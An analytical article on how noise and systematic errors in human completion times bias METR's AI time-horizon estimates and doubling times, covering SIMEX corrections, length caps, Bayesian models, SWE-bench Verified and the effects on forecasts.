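A task can be among the longest in METR's records because it takes a long time or because METR overestimated its length. The longest recorded times therefore include more overestimates than underestimates, even if the errors are unbiased across the whole suite. If METR measured those tasks again, the new times would be shorter on average, an effect called regression toward the mean.

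Suppose, purely for illustration, that true lengths follow a bell curve in logarithms, centred on one hour with a standard deviation τ of 1.5. Recorded lengths add an independent error with standard deviation s. The typical (median) true length of a task recorded at r hours is then

r^λ hours, where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

For an estimated task, s is 1.05 and λ is 0.67. A task estimated at 16 hours then has a median true length of 16^0.67, or about 6.4 hours. The arithmetic mean of the possible true lengths is higher, about 9.3 hours, because a few of them are very long. The middle 80% run from about two to 19 hours, and the chance that the task really takes more than 16 hours is one in seven.

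More accurate times need less correction:

| Recorded length | Typical true length if estimated | If measured with one success | If measured with four successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 min | 20 min | 16 min |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 8.9 hours | 13.4 hours |

The same λ describes how much the success curve flattens. If every task length were an estimate, the fitted curve would be at most about two thirds as steep as the true one, and an agent with a true horizon of 6.4 hours would appear to have a horizon of 16 hours.

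METR's suite is less noisy than that overall because most of its tasks have measured times, but the times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more are estimates. METR concludes in its note that the times for most of the longest tasks are probably too high, and that this likely inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

The size of the correction depends on how much the true lengths vary. With a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 1.5, a task estimated at 16 hours would typically take 10.6 hours. The formula also assumes that METR's errors are unbiased. Excluding failed attempts makes measured times too short, and a researcher may underestimate a task that nobody has finished, so some of the longest lengths could still be too low.

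### What the confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks, then the agent's attempts, and refits the curve each time. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples. The recorded task lengths stay fixed, so a six-hour task that METR recorded at 16 hours counts as a 16-hour task in every sample that includes it.

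The bootstrap picks up some of the noise indirectly. Misrecorded task lengths make success less regular at any given length, so the estimated horizon varies more from sample to sample. But the bootstrap can't detect that all the estimates have shifted in one direction, as they did for the 16-hour agent. ErnestScribbler found that intervals widen by only 14% when they include the uncertainty in human times. This doesn't prove that the noise is harmless, because an interval of about the right width can still be centred on the wrong value.

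The intervals are wide in any case. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Errors had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they grew as models approached the end of the task suite.

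### Adding noise in order to remove it

Nobody can take the noise out of the recorded lengths, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses this to estimate what the result would have been without noise. For its March 2026 note, METR proceeded as follows:

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, k. Multiply each recorded length by a random factor whose logarithm has variance k × 0.78²/n if the task has n successful baselines, or k × 1.05² if the length is an estimate. Leave the SWAA questions unchanged.
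2. Refit the success curve and note the new horizon. Do this for 200 noisy copies of the data at each value of k.
3. Find the number c for which e^(ck) best describes how the ratio of the new horizon to the original one grows with k.
4. Set k to −1, which gives a corrected horizon equal to the original one times e^(−c).

The original data already contain one unit of noise variance, so adding k units brings the total to 1 + k, which is zero when k is −1.

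METR's correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest METR had measured at the time, by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. It raised the model's 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The illustrative formula for a suite in which every time is estimated would reduce a 12-hour horizon to 5.3 hours, a considerably larger reduction than METR's.

The uncertainty is very large. With one extra unit of noise, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%, depending on the random factors drawn. The corrected figure also depends on the curve used in step 3. METR's result implies that one extra unit of noise raised the horizon to about 19 hours on average. Extending a straight line through 12 and 19 hours back to zero noise would give about five hours, whereas METR's exponential gives 7.6. There are no data with less noise than the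 original to show which curve is right.

METR suggests that correcting for noise could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. It suggests the same correction could raise their 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, with any increase from 0% to 50% possible.

METR also combined SIMEX with other curves. The uncorrected figures below are recalculated from its corrected horizons and percentage changes.

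| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | Change in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | +9% |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | +11% |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | +9% |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |

Before the correction, the choice of curve changed the horizon by a factor of 1.4. Afterwards, all four results were within about an hour of each other, which suggests that much of the difference came from how the curves fit the noisy end of the suite. The curve with a shared slope needed little correction, probably because its slope is estimated from all the models together and so can't become unusually flat for the strongest one. It also predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's other curves did.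 Fithian's analysis confirmed that advantage over METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures, and used the shared slope as its baseline.

When METR applied the correction only to tasks with private instructions, the standard curve gave a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and the other three curves gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The published interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes), so two reasonable choices together are enough to bring the estimate to the interval's lower end.

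The correction matters much less for older models. METR found no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, although noise had lowered 80% horizons fairly consistently across models. A bias that affects only the newest models also exaggerates the latest growth. The Planned Obsolescence post describes a 2.4-fold rise, from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If only Opus 4.6 is corrected, to 7.6 hours, the rise is 1.5-fold. Opus 4.5's horizon should probably be reduced somewhat too, which would put the true rise between 1.5-fold and 2.4-fold.

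### Capping lengths at eight hours

In a cruder check without simulation, METR set every task length above eight hours to eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. The 50% horizons of older models and the 80% horizons changed less.

Some horizons stayed above eight hours even though no task in the altered data was longer than that. This is possible because the curve continues past the longest task, so a model that passes well over half of the tasks recorded at eight hours gets a 50% horizon beyond eight hours. A few greatly overestimated lengths for the longest tasks therefore can't be the main source of the long horizons. This is the more robust of METR's two results on noise because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the size or form of the errors.

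But the cap corrects only part of the problem, because it changes only the 19 or so tasks recorded above eight hours. A two-hour task that METR estimated at six hours stays at six. The cap lowers a 16-hour estimate to eight hours, but if the illustrative figures are right, it should be lowered to 6.4. The cap also shortens several tasks that METR has good reason to think really take eight hours or more. Lowering task lengths lowers horizons whether or not the lengths were wrong, so the 10–15% drop is better read as a test of how much the results depend on the longest tasks than as an estimate of the bias.

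An eight-hour cap would be useless for the tasks METR reported on in November 2026, because METR believes many of them take people far longer. An evaluator has to set any cap at a length it is confident some tasks reach, and METR has hardly any timed successes on which to base that judgment for tasks lasting weeks.

### The 2025 test on the one-month forecast

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested how random timing errors affected their forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, repeated this 10,000 times, and recorded how the forecast date changed. They ran similar tests for the choice of tasks, the agents' runs, the choice of models and the statistical settings. METR's January note reports that the timing noise had minimal impact on the results.

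Timing errors can noticeably change a horizon but shift a forecast date by much less than the forecast's own uncertainty. If noise raises every model's horizon by a factor of 1.57, the size of the effect on Opus 4.6, the horizons are 0.65 doublings too high. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, this would make the forecast date about four and a half months too early. The paper's 80% interval for that date was about two years wide.

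METR's test is SIMEX without the last step, which would estimate what noiseless data would have given. It shows how much worse the forecast gets with extra noise, and a small effect is reassuring. The best of the 2025 models tested, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the suite had tasks of up to 30 hours, so the suite's upper limit hardly affected the result. Repeating the test with Opus 4.6 as the latest model would be more demanding, because the noise now raises the horizons of the latest models and leaves the earlier ones nearly unchanged.

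The random factors may also have been too small. Kwa and colleagues derived them from baseline times, but estimated times are less accurate, and the share of tasks with estimated times has since risen from 12% to 29%.

### Treating human times as unknown

A Bayesian model could handle the noise directly. Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity and narrows the ranges as it takes in data. The true human time of each task would be one of the unknowns. A minimal version has four parts:

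- The logarithm of the true time of each task comes from a bell curve that describes the whole suite.
- Each successful baseline equals the true time multiplied by a random factor, and each estimate equals it multiplied by a factor that varies more.
- The difficulty of a task for AI depends on its true human time, with some scatter, because equally long tasks aren't equally hard.
- An agent's chance of success depends on its ability and the task's difficulty.

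Fitting all four parts together would automatically pull uncertain task lengths toward the middle, moving estimated lengths further than well-measured ones. It would also carry the remaining uncertainty through to the time horizons.

The published reanalyses do only some of this. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a LessWrong post, includes the scatter in difficulty but treats human times as known. Moss warns that its intervals are therefore too narrow, and that this could matter a lot. Nguyen and Fithian's model also treats human times as known. They list accurate measurement as one condition for a valid time horizon and assume that METR's suite meets it.

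The main obstacle is access to raw data. METR publishes the average of each task's successful times, typically two or three, but not the individual times. Moss could have assumed an error for each average, but thought that with one figure per task the answer would mostly reflect the assumption. A full analysis would need each baseliner's time on each task, preferably with a code identifying the person, the length of each failed attempt, and both figures for tasks that have an estimate and a baseline. METR's files already mark whether each length is a baseline or an estimate.

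Moss distinguishes between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random from all those of that length. This distinction affects the 80% horizons discussed below Moss's post. Some tasks are much harder than average for their length, so an agent passes 80% of randomly picked tasks only at shorter lengths. A METR researcher compared the 80% horizons for the latest model then in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5. They were about 110 minutes for average tasks in Moss's model, 5 minutes for random ones, and 42 minutes by METR's own method.

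Random tasks are the right choice for predicting success on real work, as the METR commenters agreed. But the scatter in Moss's model comes partly from real differences in difficulty between equally long tasks, which a horizon should reflect, and partly from errors in the lengths METR recorded, which should not count against the agent. The model has a single parameter for both, so it treats a badly estimated length as if the task were unusually hard or easy. The five-minute figure is therefore probably too low.

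A statistician who works with METR built a different Bayesian model that treated tasks with estimated completion times separately and defined horizons using only tasks with measured times. Its 80% horizons for the leading models were about twice METR's, though the statistician thought the selection of data explained some of the difference. SIMEX also raises 80% horizons, but by much less.

Even complete data wouldn't fully separate timing errors from real differences in how well tasks suit AI. Suppose METR estimates that a task takes people 16 hours, and most agents pass it. People may need only four hours, or the task may involve 16 hours of work that happens to suit AI. Timings from several people would show which is more likely. With only the estimate, the statistical model attributes part of the agents' success to each explanation, in proportions that depend on its assumptions.

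Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the task's recorded length and the agent's fitted curve determined its chance of success. The outcome must therefore depend on something about each task that its recorded length doesn't capture. Timing errors would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in difficulty.

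In its March note, METR planned further work on timing noise with simulations and Bayesian models. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update has a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. Its longer tasks should reduce the bias for models such as Opus 4.6. In the invented suite, adding tasks that truly take 64 hours lowers the 16-hour agent's success rate on tasks recorded at 16 hours from 60% to 50%, even if METR records the new lengths just as inaccurately. Some of the new tasks are also recorded at 16 hours, and they offset the four-hour tasks recorded at that length. The inflation then affects agents whose horizons are close to the new longest tasks instead.

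## How systematic timing errors change horizons and doubling times

A systematic error that makes all human completion times too long or too short by the same factor changes horizons but not the doubling time. If the factor grows or shrinks with task length, both change.

### The same error at every length

Suppose every recorded length r is c times the true length t. An agent's success depends on t, which equals r/c, so in terms of the recorded lengths METR's curve becomes

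p = σ(β(log h − log(r/c))) = σ(β(log(ch) − log r))

The fitted horizon is therefore ch instead of h, and the slope β is unchanged. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so every model moves up by the same distance and the trend line stays just as steep.

Suppose two models released 600 days apart have true horizons of 30 minutes and four hours. That is an eightfold increase, or three doublings of 200 days each. If slow baseliners doubled every recorded task length, the measured horizons would be one hour and eight hours, but the doubling time would still be 200 days.

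Kwa and colleagues at METR found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% made horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, which was 204 days instead of 207. Similarly, a constant twelvefold gap between outsiders' and maintainers' completion times would not change the doubling time.

### An error that depends on length

A simple way to describe an error that changes with length is

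log t = a + k log r

If k is 1, this is the constant error again. If k is below 1, the records exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, and if k is above 1, they understate it. Substituting this into METR's curve gives

p = σ(kβ((log h − a)/k − log r))

The recorded horizon R and the true horizon h therefore satisfy log h = a + k log R. Each time R doubles, log h rises by only k log 2, so the true doubling time is the recorded doubling time divided by k.

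In the example with two models, suppose the records show an eightfold increase but k is 2/3. The true increase is then 8^(2/3), or fourfold. That is two doublings in 600 days, so the true doubling time is 300 days, not 200.

The agents' results can't reveal such an error, because the curve fits the recorded lengths exactly as well as the true ones, but with a slope of kβ instead of β. Finding k requires timing people on both short and long tasks.

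### SWE-bench Verified

METR has done this on a very small scale for SWE-bench Verified, where developers estimated task lengths in four ranges. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time on this benchmark was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

METR's baseliners averaged 32.9 minutes on issues recorded at 3.9 minutes, and 131.6 minutes on issues recorded at 120. The recorded lengths differ by a factor of 31 and the baseliners' times by a factor of four, so

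k = log(131.6/32.9) / log(120/3.9) ≈ 0.40

Dividing 70 days by 0.40 gives a doubling time of about 170 days. By this calculation, progress on SWE-bench Verified was slightly slower than on METR's own tasks, not twice as fast.

This is only an illustration, because k rests on six tasks. With METR's usual spread between people, four short attempts and two long ones give an 80% range for k of about 0.15 to 0.66. The corrected doubling time could then be from 107 to 460 days, and this doesn't allow for differences between issues in the same range.

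The next table converts each model's SWE-bench horizon to baseliners' time with the formula above and compares the result with the model's horizon on METR's own tasks. This comparison is a partial check that doesn't use the six timed tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench horizon, recorded | Converted | Horizon on METR's tasks | Converted horizon divided by METR's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 min | 18 min | 6.4 min | 2.7 |
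| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 1.2 min | 20 min | 8.6 min | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 min | 39 min | 9.2 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.9 min | 39 min | 18 min | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 17 min | 60 min | 29 min | 2.1 |
| o1 | 51 min | 93 min | 39 min | 2.4 |

Before the conversion, Claude 3 Opus's horizon was nearly eight times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench. After the conversion, five of the six models have horizons two to three times as long on SWE-bench as on METR's tasks. This ratio is close to constant, and a constant ratio doesn't affect the doubling time. Estimating k from the two sets of horizons alone gives a k of 0.44 and a doubling time of 160 days.

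This agreement is encouraging but has another possible explanation. If developers had trained newer models more heavily on problems like those in SWE-bench, those models would have gained more on that benchmark than on METR's tasks even if the human time estimates had no errors.

The form of the error matters too. Outsiders may lose a fixed 29 minutes on every issue, as they did on average in the shortest range, rather than follow a power law. The horizon would then be 30 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 80 minutes for o1, and the doubling time based on these two models would be about 290 days. In the range from 15 minutes to an hour, where METR timed nobody, a typical issue would take an outsider 75 minutes under the power law and 59 minutes under the fixed addition. Telling these apart would take far more than seven attempts.

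### The November 2026 reanalysis

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while horizons changed much more. The reanalysis accounts for averages based on very few attempts, failed attempts, and rough estimates for tasks where nobody succeeded. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public.

The confidence intervals widen by 14%, less than one might expect given how inaccurate single human times are. If the uncertainty from human times is independent of the other sources, a 14% wider interval means that it accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the total variance. Most of the rest comes from which tasks METR happened to include and how the agents' runs turned out.

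The shared error that changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 is the constant error derived above. Counting failures raised horizons by 28–47%, which is also nearly a constant factor. Even if it raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, total growth would increase by a factor of only 1.15, or about a fifth of a doubling. The 2025 paper covers almost 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3.

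A change of less than 10% is also small compared with the uncertainty METR already reports. Kwa and colleagues give the 207-day doubling time a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, or about 20% below the estimate to 16% above it.

The result is good evidence that noisy baselines did not create the exponential trend. It is weaker evidence about errors that differ between short and long tasks. For example, stronger baseliners may have been assigned to harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

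### Long tasks that nobody timed

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons argues that even an error correlated with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But it also reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR systematically overestimates or underestimates their lengths, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

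The same timing error changes the estimated doubling time more when the period studied contains fewer doublings. Suppose the recorded times are correct for tasks at the oldest model's horizon but off by a factor of two at the newest model's horizon, with the error growing steadily in between. This adds or removes one doubling, which matters little over a period with 12 doublings but a lot over a period with three.

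ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The last row of the table assumes a full year at the 2025 rate.

| Period | Recorded growth | Recorded doubling time | If the longest tasks really take half as long | If they really take twice as long |
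|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3 | 2 seconds to 110 minutes | 207 days | 226 days | 191 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 minutes to about 5 hours | 131 days | 156 days | 113 days |
| One year at the 2025 rate | 6.5-fold | 135 days | 214 days | 99 days |

Overestimating the human completion times of the longest tasks by a factor of 2 would be enough to produce all of the apparent acceleration over the historical rate. A factor of 1.7 would be enough to explain the difference between 2024 and 2025 alone. Individual estimates are often this far off, but these effects would require most of the long tasks to be overestimated, by this much on average.

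The direction of the error is uncertain. Dropping failed attempts makes recorded task lengths too short for tasks that some people finished, but noise probably inflates the longest recorded lengths, mainly for tasks with estimated times.

Dropping failures could have a large effect over a narrow range of task lengths. In the earlier calculation with an eight-hour limit, tasks with true lengths of four and eight hours are recorded at 3.1 and 4.3 hours. k is about 2.1 within that range, so a model's progress through it would look less than half as fast as it was. Between one and two hours, k is only 1.05. A single value of k for the whole suite hides this difference.

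METR's test of capping task lengths at eight hours suggests that overestimating the lengths of long tasks has had a modest effect on the trend since 2023. If only the newest model's horizon fell by the 10–15% found in that test, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 135. But the cap doesn't change the lengths of the shorter tasks that largely determined the 2025 models' horizons.

Cunningham's point applies even more to the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November 2026. If METR overestimated the human completion times for all of those tasks by a factor of two, the error would appear once, when models become too capable for the old suite to measure. It could add as much as one doubling to the horizon within a few months, and anyone fitting a line to the most recent models would mistake this for a burst of progress.

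### Stronger people on harder tasks

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the recorded times understate the difference in length between short and long tasks. That makes k greater than 1, so true progress would be faster than the recorded times suggest.

The bias would have to be strong to matter much. Suppose the people who did one-minute tasks were typical and those who did eight-hour tasks were twice as fast, with a steady change in between. Then k is 1.11, and a recorded doubling time of 131 days becomes 118 days. If lasting differences in speed account for half of the variance between baseliners, people who are twice as fast as typical are in about the top tenth of the pool, so METR would have needed to reserve its longest tasks for them to produce this bias.

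METR could test this with its existing timings by checking whether people who later received long tasks had been faster than others on the same short tasks.

For the shortest tasks, the bias may work in the opposite direction. METR's own employees answered the SWAA questions, which take seconds, and they may be faster than its contractors. If so, using contractors' times instead would lengthen both the earliest models' horizons and the long-run doubling time.

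METR argues in its January note that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough recalculation supports this. With the other models' horizons unchanged, the long-run doubling time is about 185 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and about 215 days if it is three seconds. This sixfold range at the start of the series is much wider than any likely difference between employees and contractors, but it changes the doubling time by less than the published interval allows.

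### Reading time on short tasks

If reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer take m minutes on every task, the recorded length r contains only r − m minutes of actual work. The value of k at a given length is then

k = r / (r − m)

This is large for short tasks and close to 1 for long ones. The next table uses 2.5 minutes, the low end of what METR observed for a ten-minute task.

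| Recorded length | Actual work | k |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.7 |
| 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 1.3 |
| 30 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.1 |
| 5 hours | 4 hours 57.5 minutes | 1.0 |

Subtracting this overhead would reduce GPT-4's horizon from 4 minutes to 1.5 but leave Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged at about five hours. The horizon would then have grown nearly 200-fold between the two models instead of 75-fold, and the doubling time since 2023 would fall from 131 to 107 days. In this example, subtracting a few minutes of reading time changes the recent trend about as much as a twofold error in the times for the longest tasks does.

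Correcting for reading time would barely change the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the SWAA times exclude most of it. The correction would lower GPT-4's horizon, making growth slower before 2023 and faster afterward. If reading time has distorted METR's chart, it has made the acceleration look smaller than it was, whereas overestimating the length of long tasks would have made it look larger.

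Whether to subtract overhead, such as time spent reading instructions, depends on what the horizon is for. Someone hired to do the task would also have to read the instructions, so the full time is right for comparing labour. It is less suitable for measuring difficulty, because reading a page of instructions takes a person minutes but is easy for a language model.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

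Nguyen and Fithian found a different irregularity in short tasks, a flat stretch in the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs. To find it, they replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and jointly estimated the curve, each task's difficulty and each AI's ability.

They tested their two versions of this model by repeatedly fitting each to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new horizons for some of these AIs fell outside METR's published 95% intervals, while the estimates for the strongest AIs hardly changed.

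In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large rise in the horizon. A 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings longer than a 4-minute one, but an AI with the longer horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at any task length. Doubling times based mainly on AIs in this range are therefore hard to interpret. One example is METR's 143-day figure for 2024, which serves as the comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the models behind that figure had horizons under 30 minutes.

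The paper does not propose a cause for the flat stretch. Reading time is a possible explanation, but a fixed overhead would have the opposite effect. If every task included 2.5 minutes of overhead, tasks recorded at 4 and 10 minutes would contain 1.5 and 7.5 minutes of work, so difficulty should rise unusually steeply between them.

Overhead could flatten the curve only if it varied a lot between tasks, so that some counted as long merely because they had long instructions. Even then the effect seems too small. If the overhead share varied evenly across the 25–75% range that METR observed on short tasks, independently of the work, the relation between recorded time and difficulty would be about one sixth less steep, but the observed relation is much flatter than that. Inaccurate estimates could contribute, as could some quick tasks that happen to be hard for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian note that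 where the curve is flat and difficulties vary widely, human time may be the wrong predictor.

Their result does not undermine the overall exponential trend. When they plotted the AIs' estimated abilities, rescaled to match METR's chart as closely as possible, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method may therefore measure ability well but assign the wrong human times to some ability levels. A doubling in the middle of the chart doesn't represent the same change in human time as a doubling elsewhere.

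The same could happen with longer tasks. The data end at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relation to remain straight beyond that. If it were flat between one day and one week, a small improvement in the AIs could make horizons jump from one day to one week.

### Effects on forecasts

If the horizon keeps doubling every D days, the time until it rises from h to a target H is

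D × log₂(H/h)

The 2025 paper uses o1 as an example, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month task takes 167 working hours, which is eight doublings away, so the horizon would reach one month in 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon adds one more doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

| Correction | Change in the date of a one-month horizon |
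|---|---|
| All horizons half as long | 0.6 years later |
| All horizons shorter by a factor of 2.3 | 0.7 years later |
| All horizons shorter by a factor of 12 | 2.1 years later |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 0.5 years later |
| Doubling time twice as long | 4.8 years later |

A 10% error in the doubling time, the largest ErnestScribbler found, therefore matters about as much as a twofold error in every human time. The acceleration that Cunningham's objection puts in doubt matters more, because eight doublings take 3.0 years at the 2025 rate of one every 135 days and 4.6 years at the historical rate of one every 210 days.

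A horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025 would grow to 17 hours in a year at the historical rate and to 33 at the 2025 rate. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year because she didn't know which rate would apply, and she later revisited that forecast in the Planned Obsolescence post. According to Faisal's report, the best models have since passed 24 hours and reached about a working week, though this depends partly on METR's estimates for its new long tasks.

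Forecasts of AI time horizons would remain uncertain even if human times were measured perfectly. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to METR's data while treating every human time as exact. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The effects of the two kinds of error also differ less when the target is closer. Going from a horizon of one 40-hour working week to one of a month takes two doublings, or about seven months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. Halving the starting horizon adds 3.6 months, and doubling the doubling time adds about seven. The constant error therefore causes half as much delay as the error in doubling time, compared with an eighth as much in the o1 example.
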